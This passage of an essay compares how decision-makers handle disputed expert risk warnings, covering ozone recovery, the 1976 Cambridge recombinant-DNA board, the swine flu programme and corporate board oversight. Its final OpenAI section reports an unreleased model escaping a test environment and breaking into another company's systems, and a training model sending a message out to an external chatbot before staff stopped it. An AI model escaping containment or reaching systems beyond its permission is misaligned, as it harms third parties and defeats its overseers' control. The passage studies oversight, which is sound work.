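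Regular review can also expose a mistake in the original rules, although that may take decades. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up to make other products, because governments assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that emissions of these chemicals are now holding back the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay the recovery by up to a decade.

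### The recovery so far

Every country has ratified the treaty, and UNEP (2022), the UN's environment programme, reports that nearly 99% of the banned substances are no longer used. In its 2022 assessment, the latest published in full, the science panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and adds that they depend on current policies staying in place. The panel has released the executive summary of its 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

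A single year reveals little about the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes its size to an unusually powerful ring of winds that kept the air over Antarctica cold. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. Scientists need long, unbroken records to distinguish the effects of weather from recovery, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to keep them is disappearing.

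### One success

The negotiators' decision in September 1987 was reasonable because they had a plausible mechanism for ozone loss, a careful assessment and a first step that cost little compared with the possible harm. Benedick says later findings vindicated them, because the models had underestimated the damage. But they could not have known that at the time, and their decision would have been just as reasonable if the ozone hole had turned out to be natural.

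The treaty is proof that governments can act together on a disputed forecast, but judging how often they would be right to do so would also require studying false alarms.

The case was also unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the replacements. The expected victims included voters in the countries that had to pay. Above all, the harm built up slowly and measurably, so governments had time to discover that the treaty they signed in 1987 was inadequate and to strengthen it. If ozone had collapsed everywhere as suddenly as it did over Antarctica, a 50% cut with a review a few years later would have been far too late.

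## Two American decisions of 1976: recombinant DNA and swine flu

In 1976, Americans faced two decisions about biological dangers that nobody had yet seen. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could carry out certain genetic experiments, and President Gerald Ford had to decide whether to vaccinate the whole country against a new strain of flu. Neither the councillors nor the president could check the science. The councillors heard scientists contradict each other in public, while Ford's advisers appeared to agree.

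### The scientists' pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the dispute to 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object that the work would involve *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the part of the work that involved *E. coli*.

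New enzymes soon made such joins easy. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind might make bacteria resistant to more antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work. One panel proposed elaborate precautions. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that could cause epidemics, and they had to admit they had too little. A layperson could have asked the same question and understood the answer.

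On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that the public would demand a say, and described how courts might hold them liable for accidents. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The next morning they voted that most experiments could resume with safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the letter calling for the pause.

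The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, on a scale from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory had controlled access and lower air pressure than its surroundings. The guidelines also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside the laboratory.

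Biologists were less united than the vote suggested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) described three schools of thought among equally well-informed specialists. The first thought the dangers were exaggerated, and some of its members accepted the guidelines only because they feared the public would demand more. The second supported the guidelines. The third wanted researchers to consider replacing *E. coli* with a more obscure organism, or to do much more of the work in laboratories built for germ warfare research.

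Critics objected that Asilomar had let scientists define the problem. Berg chose the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The participants concentrated on how to contain the experiments, which left little room for asking who would benefit or who should decide whether to allow them.

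The answer to Anderson's question suggests that the guest list was too narrow even for judging whether an altered bacterium would survive in the gut, which arguably only specialists could do. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, also regretted the absence of ecologists.

### Cambridge holds a hearing

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. But in a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he sensibly tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room are laypeople.

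Cambridge Day reported in a June 2026 retrospective that when people asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists talked about probabilities, and this answer was poorly received. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, recalls that residents took the scientists' willingness to pause as an admission of guilt.

The residents' inference was partly right. Scientists competing to publish had stopped promising work, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger. Their pause was good evidence that they took the danger seriously, but not that they thought an accident likely. By the threshold rule, even a small chance of an epidemic can justify a pause that does little harm. But if the public treats caution as an admission that an accident is likely, scientists who later have a worry may prefer to keep quiet about it.

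The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, later extended, on experiments needing P3 or P4 laboratories. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. The complaint is serious because a university that picks its own opponents can pick weak ones. The council also voted to set up a review board, so it did not have to rely on those speakers for long.

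### Eight residents and 75 hours of testimony

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board's members. He explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) why he had rejected two obvious plans. He thought that if he mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the first two groups would try to win over the third. He also decided against a board of biologists, because the scientists were divided and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. Judges have the same difficulty when they look for a neutral expert.

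Sullivan picked residents with no stake in the research. They included a nun, a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, and a doctor qualified in infectious diseases. The board therefore had some of the knowledge that Anderson had found missing at Asilomar. The health commissioner was to be chairman, but he gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, became chairman.

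The board's narrow task was to advise whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, ask the universities for reports and inspect laboratory designs. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the board met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from eminent supporters, NIH officials, critics and laboratory technicians. Few legislators get anything close to that much time or testimony. New York's councillors, for example, had a hearing when they took up AI in 2026. According to Cambridge Day, the board worked like a jury, listening to the arguments on each side.

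In comments printed with Park and Thacher's article, board member Sheldon Krimsky described how the board weighed what it heard. Many assurances of safety had little data behind them. Scientists reasoned by analogy, drew conclusions from evolutionary theory or extrapolated from a few results. Some members doubted that the results of tests under ideal conditions would hold up in a working laboratory.

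A layperson can raise such doubts without knowing molecular biology, but it takes a biologist to judge a particular argument from evolutionary theory.

The board finished its report in December and the council received it on 5 January 1977. It recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions:

- experiments in P3 laboratories would have to use weakened bacteria
- universities would train all laboratory staff, and test whether the organisms they made resisted common antibiotics
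- they would try to find out whether any organisms were surviving in their workers' intestines
- each university's safety committee would include a technician and an outsider from the community
- a new city committee would oversee the research

The board also asked the federal government to extend its guidelines to industry and keep a register of people who did this work, so that researchers could look for illnesses that took years to appear.

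Scientists on both sides praised the result. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton quotes George Wald, a Nobel prize winner at Harvard who opposed the research, as saying that the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who headed Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was about the weakened bacteria, a precaution he thought would be enough for the more dangerous P4 experiments.

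Wald's praise is more informative because the board had decided against him. But both men were judging how the board had worked, so their approval does not prove its rules were right. Krimsky's enthusiasm for the board counts for somewhat less, since he was a member of it.

The board could act without settling which scientists were right about the danger, because it had found precautions that would burden researchers little in either case. Hayes said that requiring weakened bacteria added one more safeguard "at not much trouble to the researcher". The board took the idea from a University of Michigan study.

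On 7 February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and then passed the board's recommendations 9–0. Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Another councillor, Barbara Ackerman, thought a ban would be futile. If scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

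### What the experiments found

Many of the experiments that scientists at Asilomar wanted to restrict were the ones that could show whether the fears were justified. By 1977 there was better evidence, and specialists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli, was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ.

NIH scientists also tested one of the worst fears directly, by putting the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened E. coli. Mice that ate or were injected with the living bacteria did not catch the virus, according to results published in 1979. The experiment could not rule out danger from every possible combination of genes, but because the scientists had deliberately tried to produce the feared harm, it was more informative than several years without an accident.

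The NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) had allowed for this by requiring researchers to follow the federal guidelines and any later amendments. If the NIH decided that an experiment could be done in a less secure type of laboratory, the city's own committee had to approve the change. The council could also return to the subject when the facts changed, and in November 1980 it recalled the review board to consider commercial manufacture (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). Cambridge now has about 130 biotechnology companies with permits for biological research.

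### A new flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. Most of the camp's flu cases came from a familiar strain, but in February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four soldiers, including the dead man. Scientists thought a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and nobody under fifty was likely to have immunity.

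The following year Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, asked two Harvard professors to find out how the government had responded. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) drew on official files and many interviews for their account, *The Swine Flu Affair*. They found that 13 soldiers had fallen ill with swine flu and as many as 500 had caught the virus. Searches outside the camp found no other spread between people.

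These few cases looked ominous to experts, who believed that a major change in the virus always led to a pandemic. Some thought this happened about every eleven years. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, had pointed in the *New York Times* to the outbreaks of 1946, 1957 and 1968, which are very little evidence for a cycle, and warned of another by 1979.

On 10 March the CDC's outside advisers on vaccination met under its director, David Sencer. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should make a vaccine. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others seem to have privately thought the chance was between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting. They told Neustadt and Fineberg these numbers more than a year later, when they knew no pandemic had come, so they may have remembered being more doubtful than they had been.

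Russell Alexander, a public health professor, raised the possibility of making the vaccine and storing it until there was more evidence that the virus was spreading. He asked what evidence would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone. A *New York Times* reporter at the meeting recalled that nobody answered him.

The case against waiting was serious, because vaccinated people needed two weeks to become immune and air travellers could carry flu across the country in less time. Officials also had their reputations to consider, and one warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

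### One decision instead of two

Sencer finished a memo to his superiors on 13 March. He called a widespread epidemic a "strong possibility" and set out four options. Neustadt and Fineberg think he wrote three of them for readers to reject. The fourth was to make enough vaccine for 213 million people and give it to them within three months, for $134 million. He said the government had about two weeks to choose "go or no go", because manufacturers had to order eggs to grow the virus in.

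But only manufacture depended on the eggs. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided in the autumn whether to use it. This would have saved little money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the cost, but it would have given officials six more months to watch the virus before deciding whether to inject healthy people. A White House aide, James Cavanaugh, suggested separating the two steps but dropped the idea when the health department told him how fast flu could spread. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

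Officials also stated the danger more strongly as the advice went up the hierarchy. On 10 March, most of the CDC's advisers thought any pandemic unlikely, and few expected one as severe as 1918. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked what the probability was and was told that it was unknown. He took this to mean more than zero, which was enough for him, because he thought voters would never forgive a government that had failed to act. That day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

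Even very low odds might have justified making the vaccine. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 2% and the chance that it would be as bad as Mathews feared was also 2%. The combined chance would then be one in 2,500, and the expected loss 400 lives. If the programme could have saved all of them, it would have cost about $335,000 a life, before counting the milder pandemics it might have prevented.

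Mathews and Ford still needed the figures so that they could revise them as evidence came in. Suppose officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March and thought that, if one was coming, there was an 80% chance of seeing other outbreaks by October. When October arrived without any, they should have lowered their estimate to about 2%. Because the chance was described only as "unknown" in March, there was no estimate to lower in October.

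### No hands against

Ford discussed the proposal with his officials on 22 March. They warned him that people would blame him for waste if the pandemic never came and for incompetence if it did. One aide thought the government could not retreat from Sencer's memo because somebody would leak it. Ford wanted to hear from scientists before deciding, though recollections differ on whether he asked for the best ones or for a full range of opinion.

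Cavanaugh's list for the meeting two days later included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines and disliked each other. He reasoned that if the proposal had a flaw, Salk would find it. This was a sensible test, because rivals are unlikely to agree out of loyalty. But both men had made their names with mass vaccination and relied on the same few facts from Fort Dix, so their judgments were not conditionally independent. Alexander was not invited, because Cavanaugh had never heard of him and no one who knew of him suggested him.

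In the Cabinet Room, Sencer gave a briefing and Salk and Sabin spoke in favour. Ford went round the table, then asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. When he asked for objections, there was a long silence. He offered to speak privately in the Oval Office with anyone who had doubts, and waited there for a few minutes. He then announced the programme to the press, with Salk and Sabin beside him.

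Ford had sincerely done several things that textbooks recommend, but the scientists misread him. Most of those Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed thought the decision had already been made and that they were there for show. Sencer had telephoned one of them the night before to tell him when to speak. Another later regretted not telling the president to hold off vaccination until the threat was real. Salk had a further reason to support the programme, which he saw as a chance to educate the public and narrow what he called the "immunity gap". That is an argument for vaccination in general and has no bearing on how likely this pandemic was.

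The same evening, CBS News reported that some doctors and health officials thought the programme was premature but were afraid to say so publicly. Its sources included experts inside the CDC. Within months, Sabin was arguing publicly for storing the vaccine.

Unanimity in a meeting like Ford's is weak evidence, because an adviser who would raise his hand regardless of his doubts adds as little as one of Goldman's disciples. Structured elicitation, in which experts give separate estimates under a fixed procedure, would at least have shown Ford how far apart his advisers were.

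### Vaccination without an epidemic

Injections began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and over who would pay if the vaccine hurt anyone. By then the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter without an outbreak of swine flu. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season.

The CDC had built an excellent system for tracking illness, and it detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and occasionally death, among people who had been vaccinated. Michael Hattwick, who ran the system, had expected some neurological side effects but did not know how common they would be. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all. Officials could have defended that risk during a pandemic, but it was much harder to defend when no pandemic came, and nobody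 had planned for that possibility. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never restarted mass vaccination.

Califano soon faced a smaller version of Ford's problem. In January 1977 an ordinary strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine. Califano followed expert advice and released it for people at high risk. He wrote afterwards that he had known so little that it was hard even to work out what to ask.

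### How the two decisions differed

| | Cambridge | Swine flu |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | More than seven months from the first hearing to the ordinance | Eleven days from Sencer's memo to Ford's announcement |
| Disagreement | Public from the start, with Nobel prize winners on both sides | Mostly private; no objections at Ford's meeting |
| Separate probability estimates | None in the rules, which graded experiments by type | Advisers had rough figures in mind but nobody collected them |
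| Points for reconsideration | A permanent city committee, and rules that changed with the federal guidelines | None planned between ordering the vaccine and using it |

The council could wait. Harvard's laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977, so the moratorium mainly held up MIT. Ford had a deadline, and if he had spent four months hearing testimony in 1976, he would have had no vaccine to offer that autumn. But he could have used the summer to hear the case for and against vaccinating people.

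The Cambridge board also had the moderate option of allowing the research with added precautions, which it could tighten or loosen later. The government could not undo a swine flu vaccination, but it could have begun with the people most at risk or waited for a second outbreak.

Open disagreement helped the board because each side exposed gaps in the other's evidence, but it also brought the city close to a decision driven by Vellucci's dislike of Harvard. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, we can't tell how much of the board's success came from hearing both sides rather than from having the time to listen.

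Neustadt and Fineberg criticise overconfident specialists, a premature commitment and the failure to prepare for reconsideration. All three faults were visible in March 1976 and would have been faults even if the pandemic had come. The absence of a pandemic that winter is not evidence of a fourth, because advisers who put the chance at 2% to 20% were saying that it probably would not happen.

The same caution applies to Cambridge. Fredrickson, who issued the federal guidelines as director of the NIH, argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the absence of accidents since, or by the benefits the research later brought. The board members knew about neither when they made their recommendations. If swine flu had spread that November, people might now praise Sencer for his foresight and cite Alexander's question as the kind of hesitation that leads to deaths, but it would still have been a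 good question.

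## What company boards are told about risk

Nearly everything company directors hear about a product's dangers comes from managers who want to go ahead with it. Directors are therefore often in the position of President Ford, who asked a room full of advisers for objections and heard none. In a trial, each side pays lawyers to find what the other side's expert left out, but normally nobody at a board meeting has that job.

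In the debate experiments, people judged less accurately after hearing one adviser than after hearing two, which suggests that boards may judge risk less accurately when they hear only from managers. Managers are usually more honest than the advisers in those experiments, but they also set the board's agenda and write its papers, and their careers may depend on the product.

Directors can question any employee and dismiss the chief executive, but first they have to suspect that something is missing from what they are told. Outside directors work part-time and typically meet fewer than ten times a year.

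### Good faith and blind reliance

Most large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its corporation law governs their directors' duties. Section 141(e) of that law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and officers' reports, as H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023) explains. Directors may also rely in good faith on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors believe the advice is within the expert's competence, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018).

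Such directors are "fully protected" under the statute, but Skadden (2014) warned that a Delaware ruling that year had left conscientious directors with less protection than the phrase implies. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2020) argues that the defence should cover even directors with a personal interest in the decision.

These conditions resemble Goldman's test of credentials, and they don't require a second opinion. A director who hires one reputable firm and believes its advice is in a strong legal position. If she hires another firm and it disagrees, she has to explain why she followed the first, so the law gives her little reason to look for disagreement.

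Directors can't accept whatever they hear. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. He had barely studied the terms himself, and the directors had asked him little about them. The judges said the statute on directors' use of company reports protected "good faith, not blind, reliance". A year later, Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness. Shareholders who want money from directors now usually have to prove disloyalty, which includes acting in bad faith.

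### The duty to find out

Directors can be disloyal by making no effort to learn what is happening at their company. This rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed to do this was possibly the hardest in corporation law for a plaintiff to win, and for two decades such claims nearly always failed.

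The Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders proceed with a bad-faith claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker. Three people had died in an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and the company had recalled all its products. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* describes positive tests for listeria at the company's plants from 2013 onwards, and board minutes from before the outbreak that showed no regular discussion of food safety. The shareholders alleged that managers gave the board favourable safety reports and withheld unfavourable ones.

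In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case against Blue Bell's directors proceed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's reasoning that a board shows a lack of good faith if it makes no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business. Blue Bell had nominally followed federal food rules, but that did not show that its directors were monitoring safety.

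### How safety information reached Boeing's board

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the main claim. She had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' account was true, and the case never went to trial.

According to that account, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular time to discuss it. Managers did not have to report on safety. They sent reports when they chose to, and these contained good news or business strategy. Some managers had seen warning signs before the first crash, but the board had no system for learning of them, and employees had no way to take concerns to the directors. After the first crash, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the plane was safe and treated the accident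 largely as a public relations problem.

The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Insurers paid the settlement, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and to give some employees an ombudsman they could take concerns to.

Lawyers at Weil Gotshal (2021) told boards to monitor critical safety risks, and added that it was "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes" to document that monitoring in records that shareholders could later demand. Good minutes are useful, but a board could keep them and still hear only what managers wanted it to hear.

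The duty to monitor also leaves large gaps. Directors who set up a reporting system, receive a clear warning and make a poor decision in good faith will rarely be liable. They owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so passengers can't enforce it. Delaware judges have also mostly confined it to breaches of the law. In 2009 they dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages, ruling that this danger was a business risk. The duty may therefore put less pressure on a company whose most dangerous activity is largely unregulated than on one bound by safety laws, such as an ice-cream maker.

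Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the following month experts convened by the federal aviation regulator reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Such a committee can get directors better information from managers even if employees are no more open with those managers than before.

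### The night before Challenger

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the best-documented case of a warning that never reached senior decision-makers, though NASA's managers, unlike most company directors, were engineers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reconstructed the evening of 27 January 1986 from sworn testimony.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. The forecast was for a freezing night, and cold rubber seals more slowly. In a conference call with NASA, the company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA's booster managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

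Thiokol's team left the call to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to support the launch and did not poll the engineers. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

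The officials two levels higher who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers' evidence was incomplete. They had seen the worst damage after the coldest launch, but gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, reanalysed the earlier launches, including those with no damage, which the engineers' charts had left out. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure of the seals was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F, so the harm from waiting for a warmer day would have been small by comparison.

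The warning could be lost without anyone hiding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had followed their rules. They thought the contractor had settled the matter, and the rules did not require them to report settled disagreements. After years of flights with slightly damaged seals, they had also come to regard the damage as normal.

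A warning is easily lost when several people must pass it on. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and its engineers would notice the flaw if it existed and never raise a false alarm. If a warning has to pass through four managers, and each passes it on 70% of the time, it reaches the board only 24% of the time. A board that hears nothing should still put the chance of a flaw at nearly 8%. If the engineers could write to the board directly and 90% of their warnings arrived, a board that heard nothing could put the chance at about 1%.

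NASA later gave its safety officials and engineers a way to take objections to the administrator. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* until the agency had fixed a problem with foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the foam damaged the shuttle. His decision was an informed one, though *Discovery*'s safe return doesn't prove it was right.

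### Experts on the board

Directors who understand a technology might notice what managers leave out. Most research on whether they do is about banks, which publish their losses and were severely tested by the 2008 financial crisis.

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood complicated investments well enough to approve them. They were also working for shareholders, who gain when risks pay off and can leave some of the losses to others, so the experts had no special reason to use their knowledge to make the bank safer.

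Risk committees also have a mixed record. After the crisis, Congress required American banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have one. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), René Stulz and colleagues found that setting up a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that this is not a failure, because a committee's job is to keep the bank's risk at the level its board wants, which may be higher than the current level.

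The position of the risk staff seems to matter more. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that shares fell less in the crisis at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

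None of these researchers assigned committees or risk officers to banks at random. A cautious bank may pay its risk officer well and also avoid bad loans, in which case copying its risk structure would achieve little. Banks also see some loans go bad every year, so their risk staff get feedback that people studying an unprecedented danger do not.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. Staff and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, objected, and Altman was reinstated within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

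OpenAI disputes the implication that safety was the issue. Its new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached these conclusions.

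More detail emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached court. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

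Her testimony is one person's account of a conversation, and the report of it includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI. She now runs a competing AI company, as does Musk. But she risked prosecution if she lied.

Whether the lawyers had cleared the model is what Goldman calls an exoteric question. A director who knew no computer science could have settled it by calling the lawyers, if she knew someone had made the claim. Much of what a board needs to know about safety is also exoteric. Directors can find out whether a review took place, who objected and whether the company changed its plans, even if they can't judge the review itself.

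### Who reviews a new model

OpenAI's rules have always put managers between the reviewers and the board. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes the first version, in which the chief executive appointed the members of a Safety Advisory Group and could override them, and the board could overrule him. In the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the group consists of company leaders and recommends safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject. A board committee on safety and security oversees those decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, has chaired the committee since 2024, when OpenAI said the committee could delay a release.

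In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month earlier, one of its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new approach. The company reviews a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, adds that an advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage and a board committee oversees them.

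OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue the riskiest kind of training. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-backed written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such a case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

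OpenAI has a reasonable case for leaving managers in charge of these reviews. Directors who meet occasionally can't supervise daily experiments, and the people who build a model know most about how it might fail. The company has also disclosed embarrassing failures. Any employee can propose that it publish an incident, and when people disagree, the advisory group decides.

OpenAI's account of one incident gives directors questions they can ask without technical training. On 20 September a model in training got a message out to an external chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. Any director could ask what happened in that time. OpenAI now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a board could ask to see this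 demonstrated. But that figure doesn't include the time someone takes to decide to give the order.

### Getting bad news to the board

Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board to hire and oversee the outside auditor itself and to give employees a way to complain about the accounts. Safety staff could have the same direct access to directors, including regular meetings without the chief executive.

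Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million complaints that employees of American public companies made through internal reporting systems. Companies with substantially more complaints (one standard deviation above the average) had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. This suggests that a board should not be reassured by few complaints. It doesn't prove that the complaints prevented lawsuits, since well-run companies may also encourage people to speak up.

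Letting safety staff report directly to the board has drawbacks. Directors may hear about many minor problems, and managers may stop confiding in safety staff who can go over their heads. People who choose safety work may also be more worried about the danger than the evidence warrants. The board should therefore read the original warning first, then hear the managers' answer from the managers themselves.

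Outside reviewers depend less on the chief executive, unless the chief executive hires them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. The researchers picked half the plants at random, assigned auditors to them at random, paid those auditors from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

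Pollution readings are easier to check than a judgment about future AI systems, but the results still give directors a strong reason to choose reviewers themselves and receive their reports unedited. How much access reviewers get also matters. In November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded outside assessors, but their access looked much more restricted than the "employee level" Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

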